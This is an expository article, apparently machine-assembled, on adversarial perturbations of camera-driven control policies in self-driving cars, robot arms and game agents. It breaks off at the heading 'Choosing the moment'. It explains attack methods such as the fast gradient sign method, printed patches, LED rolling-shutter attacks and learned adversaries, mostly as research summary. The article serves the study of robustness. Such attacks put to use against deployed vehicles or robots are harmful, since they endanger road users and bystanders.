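# Adversarial perturbations of vision-based control policies and their relevance to deployment safety

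## What is a vision-based control policy, and what is an adversarial perturbation?

A vision-based control policy is a function, usually a neural network, that takes camera images as input and returns an action, such as a steering command for a car, a movement for a robot arm, or a button press in a video game. An adversarial perturbation is a change to those images chosen to make the policy act badly. The change may be too slight for a person to notice, or it may be a conspicuous printed pattern that a passer-by takes for decoration. Researchers first found such perturbations in image classifiers, which label photographs. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) then showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* that they also work on control policies.

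Machines that choose their actions at least partly from camera images now operate among the public. The robotaxi company Waymo says in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that its cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. On September 22, 2026, the Chinese carmaker XPENG began the full rollout of a driving system that runs on a large vision-language-action model, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026).

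### A car that steers from one camera

*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa et al., 2016) describes a network that NVIDIA built to keep a car in its lane. Thirty times a second, the network received a picture from one forward-facing camera and returned the inverse of the turning radius, a number that was negative for a left curve, zero for straight ahead and positive for a right curve. By March 2016, the team had collected about 72 hours of human driving. They trained the network by adjusting its 250,000 parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, until its steering was close to the human driver's for the same picture. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the network steered about 98 percent of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another.

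The *state* is what is true of the world at a given moment, including the car's distance from the lane centre, its heading, its speed and what else is on the road. The *observation* is the picture, and the *action* is the steering number. The *policy*, usually written π, is the function that maps the observation to the action, so a = π(o). The network receives the picture but not the state. In the simulator that Bojarski and colleagues used before road tests, a program tracked the virtual car's distance from the lane centre and its heading, and used them to generate each new picture for the network. The network's steering then moved the virtual car, which changed the next picture. Engineers call this a *closed loop*, because each action changes what the policy observes next.

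Papers on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) often don't clearly distinguish state from observation. Huang and colleagues, for instance, define a policy as a function from states to actions, or to probabilities over actions, and allow the state itself to consist of images. The distinction matters for adversarial perturbations because an attacker can change the observation without changing the state. If an attacker alters the camera image that a car steers by, the car and the lane are still where they were, so the correct steering command is the same as before the attack.

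### Three designs, and where the images enter

Traditional self-driving cars use a *modular pipeline*, with separate stages for detection, tracking, planning and control. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes a version in which software cleans and synchronises the sensor data, detects, classifies and tracks objects, and exports a list of each object's type, position and speed. Planning software uses that list to pick a path, and a controller converts the path into throttle, steering and brake commands. The planner and controller don't receive the camera images, so an attacker who works through the camera has to corrupt the list, for example by making a cyclist disappear from it. An engineer can inspect the list afterwards and find the error.

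According to *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020), these clear interfaces make modular systems predictable within their established capabilities. The interfaces also discard information, since the pipeline commonly reduces every moving object to a box. Early errors accumulate through the later stages, and modular systems scale poorly to rare situations, according to *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026).

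An *end-to-end policy* is a single learned model that maps pixels to actions. The network in NVIDIA's car, for example, steers from camera images without first producing a list of objects. Bojarski and colleagues write that they could not clearly separate the parts of their network that extract features from the parts that steer. Investigators therefore have less to inspect after a wrong turn. More recent end-to-end policies use several cameras, sometimes with other sensors, and many output a short path instead of a steering value. Wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025) reports that Tesla's head of AI has defended using a single end-to-end network instead of separate modules. Gupta and Passerone count 8 to 11 exterior cameras on Tesla's cars and no lidar, the laser sensor that measures distance.

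A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the typical form as a = H(F(x)). The input x consists of pictures from perhaps six to eight cameras, readings such as the car's speed, and an instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection". F is a large vision-language model, which typically has an encoder that turns the pictures into lists of numbers and another part that combines these with the numbers representing the words. H turns the result into an action a, which may be steering, throttle and brake values, a series of points for the car to pass through, or text that another program converts into commands. Images enter through the encoder, so a perturbed picture can affect everything after it, including how the model relates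 the instruction to the scene.

These designs overlap. Some VLAs are end-to-end policies with language added. In others, which Hu and colleagues call dual-system designs, the large model only gives guidance and a separate planner produces the motion. VLAs also control robot arms. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) discusses a newer, related design, the world action model, which links choosing an action to predicting how the scene will change.

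Waymo's system is also a mixture. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes feeding camera images to both an encoder, which fuses them with lidar and radar for quick reactions, and a vision-language model, which interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead. A decoder uses both outputs to propose a trajectory, and a separate validation layer checks it. Waymo argues that pure end-to-end networks risk failures nobody can explain, and one of its vice presidents criticised competitors' reliance on them in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), though Waymo has a commercial interest in the alternative.

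Adding sensors does not necessarily contain an attack on the camera. Gupta and Passerone point out that if a system merges raw data or features early, a perturbation in one sensor's data can spread into the representation that all later stages use. If the system interprets each sensor's data separately before combining the results, disagreements are easier to catch, but it may lose some of the benefit of analyzing the data together.

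### Measuring the size of a perturbation

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers, one per pixel for greyscale or three per pixel for colour. A perturbation δ ("delta") is a second list of the same length, and the policy receives o + δ instead of the original picture o. The attacker looks for the δ that does the most harm within a *budget* ε ("epsilon"), the largest change the experiment allows. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri explain in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that this limit is typically meant to keep the altered picture visually indistinguishable from the original.

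"Largest change" needs a definition, which mathematicians supply with a *norm*, a rule that assigns a single size to a whole list of numbers. Three are common:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value.
- The ℓ1 norm is the total change, adding up all the individual changes and ignoring their signs.
- The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length: square each change, add the squares and take the square root.

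A four-pixel grey image might have the values 120, 130, 140 and 150 on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The table gives the size of three possible perturbations to it.

| Change to the four pixels | Largest change (ℓ∞) | Total change (ℓ1) | Euclidean length (ℓ2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2, −2, −2, +2 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| +4, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| +8, 0, 0, 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Huang and colleagues make the three norms comparable by setting each limit to the size of a perturbation that changes every value by exactly ε. For an image with d values, the limits are ε for the largest change, ε × d for the total change and ε × √d for the Euclidean length. With a budget of ε = 2 and d = 4, these are 2, 8 and 4. The perturbation in the top row meets all three limits exactly. The change of +4 to a single pixel exceeds the limit on the largest change but stays within the other two. The change of +8 is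 allowed only under the limit on total change.

The gap is much larger with realistic images. The game-playing policies that Huang and colleagues attacked received four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 values, on a scale from 0 to 1. At ε = 0.001, an attacker under the ℓ∞ limit may change each value by up to a thousandth of the range. Under the matching ℓ1 limit, the changes may total about 28, which is enough to turn 28 values from black to white. The size of a perturbation limit therefore means very little unless the norm is also given.

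Work on driving most often uses the ℓ∞ norm. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues give 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale as a typical limit for two standard attacks, which is a little under 8 steps out of 255. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, used limits of 4 and 8 steps against simulated driving systems. These limits apply to each frame separately. A policy in operation receives many frames a second, so the number of frames the attacker changes also matters. Sahu and colleagues tested attacks on every frame and attacks at intervals.

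Some perturbations, such as *adversarial patches*, are limited by their size and position rather than by how much they change each pixel. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern in the camera's view. It can use any colours, so it can change individual pixel values by almost their full range. None of the norms measures what a picture shows. They measure only changes to pixel values, so faint noise across the sky can have the same norm as a change to the few pixels that make up a distant traffic light.

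### What the attacker knows and what the attacker can reach

In a *white-box attack*, the attacker has the policy's internal parameters and can calculate which changes to the image will affect the action most. In a *black-box attack*, the attacker does not have these parameters. One approach is to send images to the policy, observe the resulting actions and improve the perturbation by trial and error. Another is to compute the perturbation on a different model that the attacker can access, then try it on the target. If it also works there, the perturbation *transfers*. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, has separate headings for white-box attacks, black-box attacks and transferability.

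"Black-box" attackers can know different amounts about their target. Huang and colleagues considered one attacker who knows the target's architecture and training method and lacks only the random numbers from which training started, and another who also does not know the training method. Perturbations became less effective as the attacker knew less, but in most of the games they tested, even perturbations computed on a policy trained with a different method lowered scores significantly. Sahu and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot even query the target, and they object that earlier studies of end-to-end driving often granted unrealistic white-box access. The objection is fair for a company's private model but weaker where developers publish their parameters, as did the developers of Transfuser and Interfuser, the two driving agents used in Sahu and colleagues' experiments.

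An attacker who knows the model still needs a way to alter its input. Sahu and colleagues distinguish three ways to do this. A *digital* attack edits the image after the camera has recorded it. This gives the attacker control over every pixel, but on a real vehicle it would generally require access to the software or the data link. Gupta and Passerone classify modifying a vehicle's software as privileged access and manipulating communicated data as remote access.

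A *physical* attack alters the scene in front of the camera, for example with a sticker on a road sign. Gupta and Passerone rate the attacker capability required as low, since a printed patch and a line of sight may be enough. The attack is still difficult because the pattern has to keep working as distance, angle and light change, and, as Lopez Pellicer and colleagues note, the attacker cannot alter the background.

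A *sensor* attack exploits the camera hardware. Sahu and colleagues simulated the effects of two such attacks in software. In one, sound waves disturb the motion sensors of an image stabiliser and blur the picture. In the other, electromagnetic interference puts coloured strips across the picture. GhostStripe, an attack that Gupta and Passerone describe, involves both the scene and the sensor. It uses light-emitting diodes to exploit the rolling shutter, the mechanism by which many cameras record an image row by row, so that the recorded picture contains stripes that people at the scene cannot see.

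An attack has *component-level success* when it makes one part of the system err, as when a detector misses a stop sign in one frame. A *system-level failure* occurs when the whole system does something wrong, as when a car drives past the stop line. Sahu and colleagues observe that most earlier work tested components in isolation, so it did not capture how far an error spreads through the system.

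Three questions follow from these definitions. What do adversarial perturbations do to controllers in simulation, on robots and on the road? If a policy goes wrong on a scene that a person would still recognise, is that a real failure of the policy, or could the altered image have justified a different action? Do small perturbations matter in deployment, where an attacker may have easier ways to cause harm and where there is no attacker on most days?

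## How can a change too small to see alter the chosen action?

A neural network policy computes its action from thousands of pixel values. An attacker can change every pixel slightly, each in the direction that counts against the policy's preferred action. The changes are too small to notice, but their combined effect can be large. An attacker with access to the policy's parameters can find those directions with a single calculation.

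### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced this calculation for image classifiers in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and called it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It uses the *loss*, a number that is low when a network gives the correct label a high probability. Training changes the network's parameters to lower the loss, whereas FGSM keeps the parameters fixed and changes the image to raise it.

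A game-playing policy has no correct labels, because nobody has marked the right button for every frame. Huang and colleagues got around this by assuming that the policy plays well, so its preferred action can serve as the label. The attack on one observation o then goes as follows:

1. Run the policy on o and note a*, the action with the highest probability.
2. Take the loss J(o) = −log π(a* | o), where π(a* | o) is the probability the policy gives to that action. The loss rises as the probability falls.
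3. Compute the gradient g, a list with one number for each pixel value. Each number is the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises.
4. Add ε to every value with a positive gradient and subtract ε from every value with a negative one. In symbols, δ = ε · sign(g).

The last step comes from treating the loss as a straight-line function near o:

J(o + δ) ≈ J(o) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

Each pixel value contributes its own term, and its δ can be anywhere from −ε to +ε. The term is largest when δ is +ε for a positive gradient or −ε for a negative one. If every δ is chosen this way, the loss rises by about ε times the sum of the gradients' absolute values.

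Computing the perturbation takes an extra step for a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the future reward from each action and always takes the action with the highest estimate. A very small change to the image usually doesn't change that choice, so the gradient is zero and the attacker can't use it to work out how to alter the image. Huang and colleagues therefore converted the estimates into probabilities when computing the perturbation, but the policy still took the action with the highest estimate.

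Under other norms, the best change is different. With an ℓ2 limit, the attacker changes each value in proportion to its gradient. With an ℓ1 limit, the attacker changes only the few values with the largest gradients, pushing them to black or white.

### How the small changes add up

Suppose a Pong policy computes its preference for moving the paddle up rather than down as a weighted sum of its pixel values. It has 28,224 input values, the same number as Huang and colleagues' Atari policies. Some weights are 0.01 and the rest are −0.01, and ε is 0.001.

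If the attacker matches every sign, each value shifts the output by 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, all in the same direction. The total is 28,224 × 0.00001, or about 0.28. If the signs are random, most of the shifts cancel, and the typical total is √28,224 × 0.00001 = 168 × 0.00001, or about 0.0017. The matched change would make a policy that preferred "up" by 0.2 switch to "down", while the random change would hardly affect it.

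The matched change is 168 times as effective as the random one, although it changes no pixel by more. That ratio depends only on the number of input values. Doubling a picture's width and height quadruples the number of values, which doubles the ratio. Goodfellow and colleagues give the total shift as ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. The shift therefore grows with the size of the picture, unless the weights shrink to compensate.

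With equal weights, the matching ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets also give a shift of 0.28. Real weights are unequal, so an attacker with an ℓ1 budget can do more damage by putting all of the change where the weights are largest.

### The 2017 experiments on Atari games

Huang and colleagues tested FGSM on Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained policies for each game with three reinforcement learning algorithms (DQN, TRPO and A3C), starting from five sets of random parameters. They attacked up to three of the best policies for each combination of game and algorithm and averaged the score over ten runs.

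In many cases, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001 cut the score by half or more. All three algorithms produced vulnerable policies, and DQN's were the most vulnerable, especially in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. At the same ε, the ℓ1 attack did the most damage, as expected from the arithmetic for unequal weights. It was also the easiest to see because it changed a few pixels by a large amount, which in Pong created a fake ball.

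Perturbations were usually less effective on policies other than the one used to compute them. But for most combinations of game and algorithm, ℓ1 perturbations worked nearly as well on a policy trained with a different algorithm as on the original policy.

Random noise appears to do much less harm than an adversarial perturbation of the same size. In *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, Kos and Song (2017) compared FGSM with random noise on a Pong policy that received 42 by 42 pixel images. Noise of up to 0.02 per pixel made little difference, and noise of up to 0.05 severely reduced the score. FGSM succeeded at 0.001, at least twenty times smaller than the noise needed. The linear example predicts a roughly similar ratio, 42, for an image of this size. The comparison is rough because the noise could only brighten pixels, whereas FGSM brightens some and darkens others.

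They also varied how often they attacked. Perturbing only every tenth frame did little. Computing a new perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it on the frames in between worked as well as computing one for every frame, which suggests that the harmful direction changes slowly during play. The best-timed attack perturbed a frame only when the policy's own estimate of future reward was high. It did far more damage than perturbing every tenth frame, although the two attacks changed a similar number of frames per episode (about 120 and 125, respectively).

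### Would the perturbation survive in a camera image?

An ordinary camera image stores each value as an 8-bit whole number from 0 to 255. On the 0-to-1 scale, one step is 1/255, or about 0.0039, so a change of 0.001 is only about a quarter of a step. If a value starts on one of the 256 levels, adding 0.001 and rounding to the nearest level returns the original value. Huang and colleagues noted that their perturbed images were indistinguishable from the originals after conversion to 8 bits.

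An attacker therefore could not deliver this perturbation with a sticker or an altered 8-bit image file. They would have to change the numbers inside the computer, after the software converts the image to decimals and before the network receives it. Halved scores at ε = 0.001 are not evidence that anyone could attack the same policy through its camera.

When a change too small to see alters the chosen action, it is evidence of a flaw in what the policy learned. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier should not respond differently to two inputs that differ by less than the sensor can record. The same reasoning applies to a policy. A change of a quarter of a brightness step carries no information about where the ball is, yet it changed the chosen action often enough to halve the score.

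Rounding also gives no protection against slightly larger changes, because a full brightness step remains after rounding. In the linear example, changing every value by a full step would shift the output by 1.1 instead of 0.28, and people would still be very unlikely to notice the change in the image. Goodfellow and colleagues changed an image classifier's answer with a perturbation about the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

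### Why are trained networks so sensitive?

The arithmetic is exact for a linear model. Researchers disagree about how far it explains real networks, which are not linear.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too close to linear. Designers choose nearly linear components because these make training easier. As evidence, they attacked a simple linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6 percent to 99 percent at ε = 0.25, a large perturbation, though people could still read the digits. Near-linearity would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained for the same task would end up close to the same linear function. Earlier explanations had attributed the vulnerability to extreme nonlinearity. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in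 Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) describes the first of them, which treated adversarial examples as pockets in the space of possible images that a network would rarely encounter.

Later measurements are evidence against the linear explanation, which assumes that a network's response along the FGSM direction is close to straight. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) developed a way to find every point at which a network's response bends along a straight line between two images. On several networks, they found more bending along the FGSM direction than along random directions. They also found that networks trained with one robustness method were considerably less nonlinear, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues had expected that resistance to attack would require models that were more nonlinear.

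Kos and Song took one Pong frame, perturbed it along the FGSM direction and a random perpendicular direction, and mapped which action the policy chose at each point. The map was fragmented, even after they merged buttons that have the same effect in the game, whereas a linear policy would have produced a few regions with straight borders. FGSM can still work on such a nonlinear policy because the gradient only has to point somewhere harmful within a very short distance. High dimension and local slope probably explain why tiny changes add up, but they don't explain why training produces those slopes.

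Another explanation, proposed by Ilyas and colleagues in 2019, is that training images contain features that help with prediction but that a small change can reverse. Training rewards accuracy, so it pushes a network to use them. A driving policy, for example, might rely on a faint texture that usually accompanies a left bend, and an attacker could erase or imitate that texture with a change of a few brightness steps. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* reports that when Ilyas and colleagues removed the fragile features from the training images, the resulting classifiers were less vulnerable but also less accurate.

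If policies learn fragile features, a perturbation that exploits one of them should work in many situations. Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, tested this on six Atari games. Korkmaz computed a perturbation along a sensitive direction from a single frame, then added it to every frame of a different episode or game. Because a changed action is not necessarily worse, Korkmaz measured lost score, from 0 for no loss to 1 for a result as bad as always choosing the worst action. Random noise of the same size produced losses between 0.03 and 0.08.

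The loss in performance was between 0.52 and 1.0 when the direction came from another episode of the same game, and between 0.31 and 0.99 when it came from a different game. In James Bond, the fixed perturbation did more harm than a new one computed for each frame (0.61 against 0.10), because it kept pushing the policy towards one action that stopped it from jumping far enough over obstacles. Korkmaz also added directions from ordinary policies to the input of policies trained to resist perturbations in the same game, and the loss was between 0.40 and 1.0.

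This is good evidence that sensitive directions are shared between frames and between networks. The evidence that they carry over between games is less consistent. The figures above come from a method that concentrates the change on fewer pixels. With a second common method, directions from other games did about as little harm as noise in three of the six games. Korkmaz attributes the shared directions to fragile features in the games themselves. But the policies all came from the DQN family and played games from the same console, so similar networks and training may be part of the reason.

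### Agents that learn a model of the world

The 2017 policies chose each action from the last few frames. Many newer agents have a *world model*, a learned model that predicts how the agent's actions will change what it observes. In the Dreamer family of agents, an encoder compresses each frame, and the world model combines the result with information from earlier frames into an internal state. An *actor* network uses this state to choose an action, and a *critic* network uses it to estimate future reward. Carrying information across frames could weaken an attack, because clean frames may correct a perturbed one, or strengthen it, because an error may persist.

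In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) attacked four Dreamer-type agents on 20 simulated tasks. They used FGSM and a multi-step version, which takes ten smaller gradient steps and trims the perturbation back to the budget after each one. They averaged performance over a range of budgets, with 1 meaning a full score at every budget. On robot manipulation tasks, the most robust agent scored 0.87 under random noise and between 0.47 and 0.65 under five gradient attacks. On tasks such as balancing and walking, it scored 0.82 under noise and between 0.35 and 0.42 under attack. Kos and Song had also found that chosen perturbations reduce performance more than random noise does.

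The most damaging attacks usually targeted something other than the chosen action. Across 80 combinations of agent and task, the strongest attack was lowering the critic's estimate in 32 and making the actor less certain in 28. Pushing the actor's output away from its normal value was strongest in only 12. The critic does not choose the action, but it receives the same input as the actor, so a perturbation that lowers the critic's estimate can also disturb the actor.

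Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of memory on four of the tasks. The same agent scored 0.44 when they attacked the critic's estimate in every frame, 0.68 when they attacked every second frame, 0.89 for every fourth and 0.94 for every sixth, which is close to its score under random noise. Enough clean frames therefore seem to repair the internal state. Attacks in the first half of an episode did more damage than attacks in the second half, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to errors that persist in memory. In some tasks the reason may be simpler, since a simulated walker that falls over early has to get up again regardless of its memory.

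The choice of attack greatly affects how vulnerable an agent appears. In *WMAttack*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2026) built a program that searches over attack types and settings, and ran it against DreamerV3 on 26 Atari games and 20 continuous-control tasks. The mean loss on Atari was 103 percent of the normal score, which is possible because some scores can be negative. One game, Private Eye, raised that mean with a loss of more than 700 percent. Without it, the mean is 79 percent, compared with 41 percent when they chose attack settings at random. On the control tasks, the mean loss was 68 percent. The search also found damaging attacks on three other world-model agents, including one that plans with a different kind of network.

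Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *CIVA* that harmful perturbations to DreamerV3 are mostly combinations of a few basic patterns. They computed 600 perturbations that lowered the critic's estimate, each a list of 12,288 numbers. Combinations of 32 patterns accounted for more than 95 percent of the perturbations' total strength. An attack restricted to those patterns reduced the agent's Pong score from 21 to 3 and its score on a walking task from 952 to 704, a loss of 26 percent. Using 32 random patterns instead reduced the walking score by only 7 percent. This fits Korkmaz's finding that the same directions stay harmful across many frames, although Wang and colleagues ran only five episodes per task.

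The budgets in these experiments are far larger than 0.001. Wang and colleagues allowed 24 brightness steps out of 255, or about 0.094, and reported that a much smaller budget barely hurt the agent. That may reflect the weakness of their attacks more than the robustness of DreamerV3. Guo and colleagues cut the score on the same walking task by 45 percent with only 10 steps, though they attacked a separately trained copy of the agent. Even 10 steps is about 39 times the budget that often halved scores in 2017. The larger perturbations are also not reliably invisible. Wang and colleagues' altered Pong frames scored 0.57 on an index of structural similarity, where 1 means that two pictures are identical. The 2026 results show that agents with world models are vulnerable to chosen perturbations, but not that they fail under changes as small as those of 2017.

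Guo and colleagues also recorded how often the attack changed the agent's action, and found that this was only weakly related to the loss of reward. In an easy task where a simulated arm has to reach a target, the attack changed 94 percent of the actions but reduced the reward by only 14 percent.

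## When does a wrong action become a failed task?

A control policy usually has a chance to correct a wrong action. If it steers slightly wrong on one image, the next image shows the car in its new position, and the policy can steer back. This may be why Guo and colleagues could change nearly all of a simulated arm's actions without reducing its reward much. But the closed loop can also make an attack worse, because a series of wrong actions can put the system in a state from which it can't recover. An image classifier can't correct or compound its errors in this way, because its output for one image doesn't affect the next image.

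### A lane-keeping example

Let e(t) be a car's distance from the lane centre at frame t, in metres, with positive values to the right. At each frame, the policy estimates this distance from the camera image and removes a tenth of it. An attacker alters the image so that the car appears to be b metres further right than it is. The car then moves according to

e(t+1) = e(t) − 0.1(e(t) + b)

The attacker's b appears only inside the correction. The other e(t) is the car's true position, which the attacker cannot touch.

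If the car starts in the centre and the attacker sets b to 0.5 m for a single frame, the car moves 5 cm to the left. The policy then receives the true position again and removes a tenth of the remaining error each frame, so less than half of the 5 cm is left after seven frames. If the attacker instead holds the same bias for 20 frames, the car ends up 0.5 × (1 − 0.9²⁰) = 0.44 m to the left. Those 20 frames last two thirds of a second at 30 frames a second, the rate of NVIDIA's lane-keeping car.

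| When the attacker applies a bias of 0.5 m | Furthest the car gets from the centre |
|---|---|
| One frame | 5 cm |
| Every frame, alternating left and right | 5 cm |
| Every tenth frame, same direction | 8 cm |
| 20 frames in a row, same direction | 44 cm |
| Every frame, same direction, indefinitely | approaches 50 cm |

The alternating attack can make the policy steer wrongly indefinitely, but the car never gets further off course than it does after one bad frame. The number of wrong actions is therefore a poor measure of the damage. Errors in a consistent direction add up faster than the policy can correct them, while isolated or contradictory errors mostly cancel. Even a constant bias stops pushing the car away once it is 50 cm to the left, because the altered image then shows it in the centre and the policy stops correcting. To push the car further, the attacker has to keep increasing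 b.

The example leaves out the car's heading and inertia, which would further reduce the effect of a single frame. Many cars also track objects such as road signs over several frames, so one missed detection may change nothing.

### Errors that later actions cannot undo

Recovery in the example requires enough room. With a barrier 40 cm to the left, the 20-frame attack ends in a collision, and steering correctly afterwards doesn't help. In other tasks, one wrong action may be enough to cause failure if it comes at a moment when the robot can't recover. A gripper that opens briefly while carrying a glass drops it, and a robot that cuts in the wrong place can't undo the cut.

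Some robot policies also choose several actions from each image. OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model for robot arms, outputs actions in chunks of eight at 20 actions a second, so each image it processes determines the next 0.4 seconds of movement.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, measured how quickly a simulated arm controlled by this model gets into a state it cannot recover from. They used long manipulation tasks that the policy always completed when no patch was present. They placed an adversarial patch over about 5 percent of the image in both of the arm's camera views, removed it after a set number of chunks, and let the same policy continue with clean images. The policy could still complete its task in 70.7 percent of episodes when they removed the patch one chunk after it began to affect the actions, and in 36.2 percent when they removed it after five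 chunks, or two seconds.

Two seconds of bad actions can be expected to lower the success rate, so Wu and colleagues compared the adversarial patch with other disturbances of the same length. A patch with random content left 95.7 percent of episodes recoverable. They also added errors directly to the policy's actions, with the same average size as the errors the adversarial patch had caused. Errors in a new random direction at each chunk left 89.9 percent of episodes recoverable, and errors in one fixed random direction left 87.0 percent.

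The last two figures qualify the lane-keeping example. Steering has only two directions, so a consistent error pushes the car towards one edge of the lane. A robot arm can move in many ways, and holding an error in a randomly chosen direction did little more harm than changing the direction each time. The patch did far more harm, presumably because its errors pointed in directions that mattered for the task. For example, it may have concentrated its effect on a few critical parts of the action, such as the gripper, while the random errors affected all parts. Wu and colleagues matched only the average size of the errors, which would not rule this out. They also inserted the patch digitally, so the experiment doesn't show that a printed patch would keep its effect for two seconds as the arm moves.

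### The state-adversarial decision process

Researchers usually model reward-based control as a *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward R(s, a, s′) for each step, and a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The *value* of a state is the expected total discounted reward from following the policy from that state onward.

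Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, added an attacker to this model and called the result a *state-adversarial Markov decision process*. When the true state is s, the attacker shows the policy a different state ν(s), chosen from a set B(s) of permitted substitutes. For a policy that receives images, B(s) could be every image within a budget ε of the true one. If the attacker always shows the same substitute for the same state, the value of a state is

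V(s) = Σₐ π(a | ν(s)) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The formula differs from the ordinary one only in that the policy chooses its action from the false state ν(s). The probabilities and rewards still depend on the true state s. In the lane-keeping example, ν(e) = e + b, so the policy steers as if the car were at e + b, even though the car moves from e.

The attacker in this formula is fixed. Finding the worst attacker means choosing a false observation for every state, taking into account where each resulting action leads and what the attacker could do from there. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that this control problem is an ordinary Markov decision process in which the attacker's actions are the permitted false observations, its reward is the negative of the policy's reward, and the policy under attack is part of the environment. The fast gradient sign method doesn't solve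 this problem, because it accounts for only the current action.

Defending is harder in principle than attacking. An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal *stationary* policy, which applies the same rule at every step, uses only the current state, and does at least as well as any other policy from every starting state. Under the worst attacker, there may be no such policy. The proof uses an example with three states and two actions. In state 1 only action 2 earns a reward of 1, and in states 2 and 3 only action 1 does. With γ = 0.99, collecting the reward at every step gives a discounted return of 100. The attacker can show the policy any state in place of the true one.

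| Policy | Value from state 1 | Value from state 2 | Value from state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an attacker, when attacked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always action 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always action 2 | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Choose at random, 50/50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

An optimal policy would have to match the best entry in every column, and no policy here does. To get 100 from state 2, a policy must take action 1 whatever it sees, because otherwise the attacker would show it the state that triggers action 2. But a policy that always takes action 1 gets nothing from state 1, where random choice gets 50, so the designer has to decide which starting states matter more. Acting at random can beat every fixed rule in some states because an attacker gains nothing by deceiving a policy that ignores what it sees.

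Zhang, Chen and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the loss in value, which became the basis of a training method. The loss is at most α times the largest change that a permitted perturbation can make to the policy's action probabilities, where α is 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest reward. For γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is 19,802, while the most a policy can lose is 100. The limit is therefore informative only if perturbations shift the action probabilities by less than about half a percentage point. Real losses may be much smaller, but the size of α reflects how far small differences at each step could accumulate.

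### Attackers that plan ahead

In some tasks, an attacker gains nothing by planning ahead, because an attack without planning already produces the worst possible result. Zhang, Chen and colleagues attacked every frame of Pong with a ten-step gradient method, and an ordinary policy's score fell from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst. Their perturbation budget was 1/255, one full brightness step, which is large enough to survive rounding.

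Planning matters more to an attacker in tasks where forcing a wrong action is not always the most harmful choice. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) gives an example on a small grid with a reward in one cell and a penalty in another. The best and worst routes pass through the same cell and continue to the right from there. An attacker who forces a wrong action at every step prevents the agent from moving right at that cell, which keeps it from reaching the penalty. The most harmful attacker lets the agent move right there and interferes later.

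An attacker can learn such plans by trial and error, because finding the most damaging attack is an ordinary control problem. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a network to perturb what simulated walking robots observed. The network needed no access to the policies' parameters. A four-legged robot called Ant normally scored 5,687. Random noise reduced this to 5,261, and the strongest earlier attack reduced it to 268, when the robot more or less stopped moving. Under the learned attack it scored −872 because it walked backwards. Another robot, HalfCheetah, went from 7,117 to −660. These policies received between 11 and 111 numbers describing the robot's body, not camera images. Qiaoben and colleagues point out that this method is inefficient for Atari images, which have more than 6,000 values.

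The 2021 paper by Zhang, Chen and colleagues also includes evidence that neural networks are only part of the problem. On another small grid, the researchers computed an exactly optimal policy without a network, then let an attacker report the agent's position as a neighbouring cell. The agent repeatedly walked into a trap. A policy that remembered its past observations and actions almost eliminated the effect, because an agent facing a fixed attacker can work out its true position from that history. But on the walking robots Ant and HalfCheetah, policies with memory but only ordinary training still scored below zero under the strongest attack.

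### Choosing the moment

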